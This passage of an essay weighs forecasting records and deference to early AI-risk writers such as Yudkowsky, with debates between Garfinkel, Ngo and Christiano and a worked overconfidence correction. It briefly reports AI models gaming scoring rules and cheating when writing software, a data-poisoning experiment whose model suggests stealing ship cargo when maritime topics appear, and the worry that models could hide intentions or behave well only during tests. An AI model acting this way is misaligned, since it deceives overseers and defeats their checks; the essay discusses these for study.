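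Forecasters should not always expect more progress, because in 2025 many of them expected too much on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes forecasts near 90%, mostly backed by sensible arguments, but the scores fell well short of that.

One forecaster, who studies AI at METR and checks their written forecasts in public, has both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. Planned Obsolescence (2026), the forecaster's blog, shows that their 2025 forecasts were somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and much too pessimistic about AI companies' revenue. In January 2026 they made forecasts for the new year, and within weeks the ones about software already looked far too low. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) recounts that by the summer, a prediction that AI wouldn't get a paper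 into a top mathematics journal also seemed to have failed, though less clearly than the forecaster first thought. Lowering expectations in response to the 2025 benchmark results would have made the 2026 forecasts even worse.

### From benchmarks to superintelligence

Even people who become good at such questions may be no better at judging superintelligence. In the 2022 tournament, the institute found no meaningful correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their views on long-term risks. The most accurate quarter didn't consistently give higher or lower estimates. This is weak evidence about whether accurate forecasters know something about extinction, because participants were so similar in accuracy and only a few of the questions were about AI, but it does mean neither side can use the tournament to claim better judgement.

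Another reason ordinary scores can't settle the disagreement is that they barely distinguish between different low forecasts for a rare event. Suppose a certain kind of disaster has a 3% chance of happening each time. By the formula given earlier for the average Brier score, someone who always says 3% will average 0.0291, and someone who always says 0.4% will average 0.0298. The second forecaster understates the danger more than sevenfold but scores almost the same. Telling the two apart with reasonable confidence would take roughly 700 independent questions about events this rare, and the whole tournament had only 172 questions. For human extinction, no forecaster could learn from the event after it happened.

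Simple rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned slow-moving trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. Someone can score well on such questions for years by predicting that nothing dramatic will happen. The people who worry most about superintelligence expect a break in the trend, so a record of successful extrapolation is little evidence about whether they are right. Having predicted several small breaks doesn't help either if a large one would have different causes.

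Results from experiments on current models may not apply to more deceptive ones. Evans noted that a consistently malicious system could answer the dinner-party question without revealing anything, and that the systems people fear most would hide their intentions. His team got clear feedback because its models did not hide theirs. Similarly, reading a model's written reasoning often helps because current models tend to write down their plans, but they are getting better at reasoning without writing. In Hogarth's terms, an environment that is kind today could become wicked if future models learned to behave well only during tests.

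### Lessons that expire

The fire commanders Klein interviewed had long careers, during which houses burned in much the same way. Alignment researchers get many more chances to be right or wrong in a year, but the models they study keep changing. Someone who had trained only GPT-3.5 on insecure code would have concluded that the training had little harmful effect on a model's behaviour outside programming. Training on the same examples had a much larger harmful effect on GPT-4o, and a larger one still on GPT-4.1.

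Fixes can mislead people in a similar way. Evans's team trained a model on recipes, mixing some that contained poisonous ingredients into a much larger number of normal ones. Only fish and seafood dishes were poisoned. The model seemed fine on general questions. Asked how to make money quickly, it suggested freelancing, but when the question mentioned the maritime industry, it suggested stealing cargo from ships. Diluting the bad data did work on the early tests, but a researcher who relied on those tests would have misjudged the model.

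Some lessons have lasted much longer. Programs steering boats in video games exploited flaws in their scoring, and much more capable models still do this when they write software. People who learned in 2016 to expect this were well prepared for 2026, but they couldn't have predicted from those games how often a modern model would cheat or which instructions would stop it.

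## How much weight should the early researchers' judgement carry now?

A defender of the early writers can object that their forecasting record is irrelevant, because Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Omohundro published arguments, which readers should assess by checking them. If the premises are true and the steps follow, the conclusion is true, whatever else the author got wrong.

### What checking an argument can settle

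The objection holds for deductions. OpenAI's record had no bearing on whether to accept its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, because a computer checked the proof. Readers can also check Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems about resources without knowing anything about them as researchers.

The support a valid argument gives its conclusion is limited by how likely its premises are to be true. Suppose an argument has four premises and a reader thinks each is 90% likely to be true. The chance that at least one is false could be as high as 40%, so the argument guarantees only that the conclusion is at least 60% likely. If the reader's confidence in one premise drops to 50%, that minimum falls to 20%. The conclusion might still be true for other reasons, but this argument would give little support for it.

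An author's record matters when a premise is a judgement that readers can't check. For example, in a 2016 introduction to AI risk, Yudkowsky relied heavily on the theorem Omohundro had used, that an agent nobody can exploit must act as if it maximises expected utility. Nobody disputes the theorem, but specialists can still disagree about whether it supports worries about AI. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected to using it that way, and critics think it shows little or nothing about how future AI systems will behave.

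Armstrong and colleagues let experts use judgement to bridge gaps in an argument, but they require a non-expert's argument to work without it. Narrowing a disagreement to one step of the argument makes it much clearer whether the author has relevant expertise. The early alignment writers could count as experts on one step and non-experts on another.

### When critics keep failing

Armstrong and his colleagues also gave the warnings some credit because the people defending them kept finding flaws in critics' easy solutions, some of which came up in question sessions at conferences. They called this a "reverse expert-opinion test" and said it was not a proof. They reasoned that if experts often come up with false counterarguments, the next one is probably false too, especially if it seems obvious.

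The strength of this evidence depends on how often the critics' answers would have failed if there were no danger. Quick answers to hard questions are usually poor, so suppose 90% would fail even then, and all would fail if the danger were real. One failure would then be evidence for the danger by a ratio of about 1.1 to 1. Ten independent failures would raise the ratio to 1/0.9¹⁰, or about 2.9 to 1, enough to move someone who thought the danger 50% likely to 74%. But critics with similar training tend to suggest the same few fixes, so ten failures may provide little more evidence than one.

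The defenders had also spent years thinking about the subject, whereas some critics had considered it only during a talk. Even if the defenders rebutted every objection, that would mostly support the weak claim that AI could be dangerous.

### Garfinkel's case

Most people don't have time to check every premise, so they defer, which means moving their own belief towards someone else's because of who holds it. In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote publicly as though AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, thought many people were adopting this view because it was Yudkowsky's, and replied with *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*.

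Garfinkel granted that Yudkowsky didn't ask people to defer to him and had probably thought about AI risk longer than anyone else. But Yudkowsky's failed forecasts about nanotechnology and his own team's AI, along with some more debatable examples, suggested a bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions. Yudkowsky also didn't seem to have publicly taken these mistakes into account. Garfinkel concluded that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has spent a long time on the subject. Garfinkel himself put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage.

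After a long discussion, Garfinkel listed several faults in the post. He had given reasons to distrust Yudkowsky's estimates but had hardly weighed them against the reasons to trust them, so he hadn't really supported his main claim. He also hadn't explained where the examples came from. A few years earlier, he had read old papers and mailing lists and got the impression that a dramatic, confident belief had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage. When writing the post, he used the examples that came to mind first, then realised he couldn't defend them as representative and so called them cherry-picked. He also said he might drop the example about the expected utility theorem, because commenters had shown him a more favourable reading of it.

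Garfinkel was honest in calling his examples cherry-picked, but readers still don't know how much to correct for the selection. Future Matters, a newsletter about the long-term future, broadly agreed with him and suspected that a more systematic review would support him. Its editors also found some objections to his method plausible.

### The price of breaking new ground

Richard Ngo, another researcher in the field, wrote the leading reply, which called Garfinkel's conclusion "transparently false". Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. But he argued that most people with cleaner records had never made big claims, and that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Because there are far too many possible ideas for anyone to examine them all, Ngo thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and less useful for deciding what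 probability to give them.

Garfinkel answered that Yudkowsky could be an unusually original thinker without giving unusually accurate probabilities. By 2022 hardly anyone in their community still doubted that AI risk deserved attention, so it mattered more whether the risk was 5% or 99%.

Ngo also thought it significant that the community had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. Garfinkel compared this to someone who said in 2020 that there was a 50% chance of full-scale nuclear war within five years. Most people raised their own estimates after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, though not to anywhere near 50%. That shift doesn't show that 50% was ever a reasonable estimate because, as Garfinkel pointed out, someone may give an early warning because they are too easily convinced.

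Another commenter argued that many of the organisations whose researchers disagreed with Yudkowsky wouldn't exist without him. This is a good reason to credit him with influence, but people who entered a field because of someone's writing are not independent judges of its accuracy. Credit for specific ideas is also hard to assign. In December 1998 Yudkowsky suggested on a mailing list that a superintelligent AI should choose its own morality. Bostrom replied that a system could be highly intelligent without having any motive to act morally, an idea that became central to the case for AI risk.

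Ngo seems right about what a reader should study, and Garfinkel about whose estimates to adopt. If a researcher proposes ten strange ideas, and one is important and the other nine are wrong, that researcher is well worth reading but shouldn't be 95% sure of their next idea.

### Does the exact probability matter?

Ngo thought that probabilities affected decisions less than Garfinkel supposed, and Shah disagreed. Shah's best example was funding work to prevent human extinction from an engineered disease, which achieves its purpose only if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway. A 50% chance of an AI catastrophe would halve the value of that work, and a 99.99% chance would divide it by 10,000. Shah had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance at 99.99%. Another participant guessed that Yudkowsky's considered view was nearer 95%, which would still divide the value by 20.

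A month later, in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, Richard Ngo (2022) gave a fuller answer, proposing to combine people's advice instead of their probabilities. He imagined someone deciding whether to apply to a famous university. One adviser thinks the applicant will probably get in and regret going. The other thinks the applicant would love it but has almost no chance. Averaging their probabilities produces a medium chance of a medium outcome, which makes applying look better than either adviser thinks it is. If asked what to do, both advisers would say not to put much effort into applying.

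Under this approach, each view gets a share of the money or time, to be spent on whatever is most important according to that view. Money for preventing disease would therefore not all go to AI, even if one view held that AI catastrophe was nearly certain. An overconfident adviser who ranks the options correctly may still give good advice, so Ngo gave more weight to whether someone's predictions were new and in the right direction than to whether their confidence was accurate.

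Someone still has to decide what share of resources each view gets. Shah pointed out that reducing a view's weight from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of the resources, so a record of overconfidence could matter a lot. Ngo conceded that there is usually less evidence about how good a person's advice is than about how accurate their predictions are.

### Was the advice good?

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *The problem of graceful deference* (2025) offers some evidence about Yudkowsky's advice. When people asked Benson-Tilsen why he was working on decision theory, he used to explain how it might eventually help control an AI's values. He now wishes he had answered that it was mainly because Yudkowsky was working on it, and because it seemed interesting and he knew mathematics.

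Benson-Tilsen considers Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the subject, but believes that deferring to him led many people to put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build dangerous AI. A newcomer who met ten of these people might have thought that they had reached the same conclusion independently, when most had copied it from Yudkowsky. Benson-Tilsen proposes that people say when they are deferring, so that others can look at the original reasoning.

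Wei Dai, a cryptographer who had criticised some of Yudkowsky's plans at the time, replied that people shouldn't have deferred to Yudkowsky on strategy at all. Dai thought Yudkowsky had wrongly believed that a small team could win a race to build AI and also make it safe, and had worried too little that trying would inspire others to join the race. He also thought Yudkowsky had written so confidently that people deferred to him too much, and that he was good at explaining the background to strategic choices but much worse at making them. Benson-Tilsen answered that people can defer too much even to the best person available.

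Ngo's reply to Garfinkel is less reassuring if Dai is right, because Ngo wanted to judge people by how well their advice would have worked, and Dai was criticising the advice. Ngo saw the main effect of Yudkowsky's influence as robustly good because it got people working on alignment much earlier. Ngo and Dai could both be right, since convincing people that a problem exists is different from choosing a plan to solve it.

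### What Christiano accepted and rejected

In his 2022 post *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano took Yudkowsky's claims one at a time, starting with 19 points of agreement. He thought powerful AI had a good chance of deliberately and permanently disempowering humanity, and that there might be no agreed warning before it could. He also thought many safety projects avoided the central difficulties. Because companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, he expected some of the biggest questions to require more careful thought and less trial and error than in most fields.

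One of Christiano's main disagreements with Yudkowsky was about two claims that he thought Yudkowsky often conflated. Christiano accepted that people must get alignment right on the first attempt that really matters, but he rejected the claim that they can't learn anything useful from experiments before then. The discovery of emergent misalignment supports him to some extent, since researchers learned, without harming anyone, how the effects of a small change in training can spread.

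Christiano also thought some of Yudkowsky's confidence came from intuition in areas Yudkowsky didn't know well, such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a neural network) and how scientific fields make progress. As an example of the second, he recalled that Yudkowsky had wrongly predicted that physicists would not find the Higgs boson. Christiano also didn't think MIRI's failure to find a formula for an AI that accepts correction was much evidence that none exists, because so few people had tried.

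Christiano preferred to compare AI training with animal breeding rather than evolution, because developers choose what to train for, while natural selection did not intend to produce anything. He expected that people who carefully bred humans to be friendly and open to correction would probably succeed, at least within the range of present human behaviour. Neither his analogy nor Yudkowsky's is a proof, but they show how much the conclusion can depend on which analogy someone chooses.

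Ngo saw Christiano's 19 points of agreement with Yudkowsky as a tribute to Yudkowsky's record. They are better evidence that Yudkowsky is worth reading than that he is accurate, because most of them concern things that nobody had tested. Christiano also stated most of his disagreements without arguing for them, so a reader who simply adopts his side is deferring to his judgement. In a later comment, he put the chance of humanity losing control in this way nearer to 20% than to 99.99%, which is still alarming.

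A sympathetic critic of Christiano's list thought uncertainty should make people more worried, not less. An oversight in a rocket's design, for example, is much more likely to make the rocket explode than to make it more efficient. This is a good reason not to feel safe, but it justifies near-certainty of disaster only if a good outcome is as narrow a target as a working rocket, and people disagree about whether it is.

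### A sceptic changes his mind

In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews went to a conference of effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good, and was dismayed to find them talking mostly about AI. He wrote in Vox that a movement that could help the world's poorest people was becoming distracted by a technology that didn't exist. In 2026 he wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong".

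Matthews had assumed that if AI was going to matter so much, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it. He now thinks they were worse at prediction than he had supposed, or less interested in it. He also trusts the people who took AI seriously early on "much, much more". When they predict something that sounds wild, such as economic growth of 30% a year, he is still very sceptical but no longer dismisses it. He now works for a large funder of AI safety research, so he has some stake in the question.

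His change of mind is evidence against laughing at odd ideas. But he said his mistake was refusing to consider that AI could be hugely important, not failing to share the early researchers' exact views on its dangers, which differed widely. Being right about AI's importance doesn't show that the community's most pessimistic members are right about extinction.

Readers who replied made a similar distinction. One, who had once expected little from AI, now thought the community had been right about AI's progress, but saw the community's effect on the danger as a separate debate. Another doubted that the community had changed much, because films had already spread the fear of superintelligent machines and companies had commercial reasons to make their products reliable. A third suggested that the early warnings might have done harm by getting the founders of AI companies interested in the technology,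 which would have started the race sooner. Someone can correctly predict that a technology will matter and still not be a good guide to what to do about it.

### Correcting for overconfidence

Readers can sometimes adjust a person's stated confidence instead of accepting or ignoring it. Suppose a writer made ten claims with 95% confidence and six came true. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because a writer who is right 95% of the time would do that badly only about once in a thousand sets of ten claims.

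To estimate how much to believe the writer's next claim at 95%, start from a uniform prior. This means treating every possible success rate, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely before seeing the record. If s of n claims came true, the average of the updated distribution is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

If six of a writer's ten claims were successes, the writer's estimated success rate is 7/12, or about 58%. With only ten claims, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%.

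The estimate also depends on the prior. A reader whose initial trust was equivalent to having seen 19 successes in 20 claims would end up at 25/30, or 83%. The 58% also assumes that the reader knows nothing about the claim itself, and most claims that a new technology will soon kill everyone should start well below even odds.

The estimate can change just as much with the choice of examples.

| How the record was put together | Came true | Estimate for the next claim |
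|---|---|---|
| All ten claims the writer made at 95% | 6 of 10 | 58% |
| A critic chose ten of 40, and the other 30 came true | 36 of 40 | 88% |
| An admirer chose ten of 40, and 12 of the other 30 came true | 18 of 40 | 45% |
| Only the six claims about dates | 2 of 6 | 38% |
| Only the four claims about how goals go wrong | 4 of 4 | 83% |

The last two rows divide the original ten claims by subject. If the next claim is about how a system will misread its goal, the writer's wrong predictions about dates may hardly matter. But dividing the record leaves less evidence in each part, and it lets an admirer pick the part that looks best. Garfinkel groups Yudkowsky's current warnings with the failed nanotechnology forecast, but a defender could group them with Yudkowsky's claims about stated goals, many of which have held up better.

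Nobody can do this calculation properly for Yudkowsky, because he attached probabilities to few of his early claims and nobody has a complete list of those claims. But even a rough correction can change a decision. In Shah's example, a 95% chance of AI catastrophe divides the value of preventing an extinction-level disease by 20, while a 58% chance divides it by only about 2.4. A funder who would have abandoned the work at 95% might well continue it at 58%.

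### Rules both sides could use

Garfinkel and Ngo disagree about how much weight to give Yudkowsky's judgement, but neither wants people to adopt his stated probabilities unchanged. Both could probably accept these rules.

- Check the steps of an argument yourself where you can, and use the author's record only for the premises you can't check.
- Read original thinkers even if they are often wrong, but don't treat their originality as evidence that their probabilities are accurate.
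- Before using someone's record, ask who chose the examples and whether those claims resemble the new one.
- If you hold a view mainly because someone else does, say so and name the person.
- Find out whether your decision would change if the probability was 20% instead of 95%. If it wouldn't, you can act without settling whose number is right.
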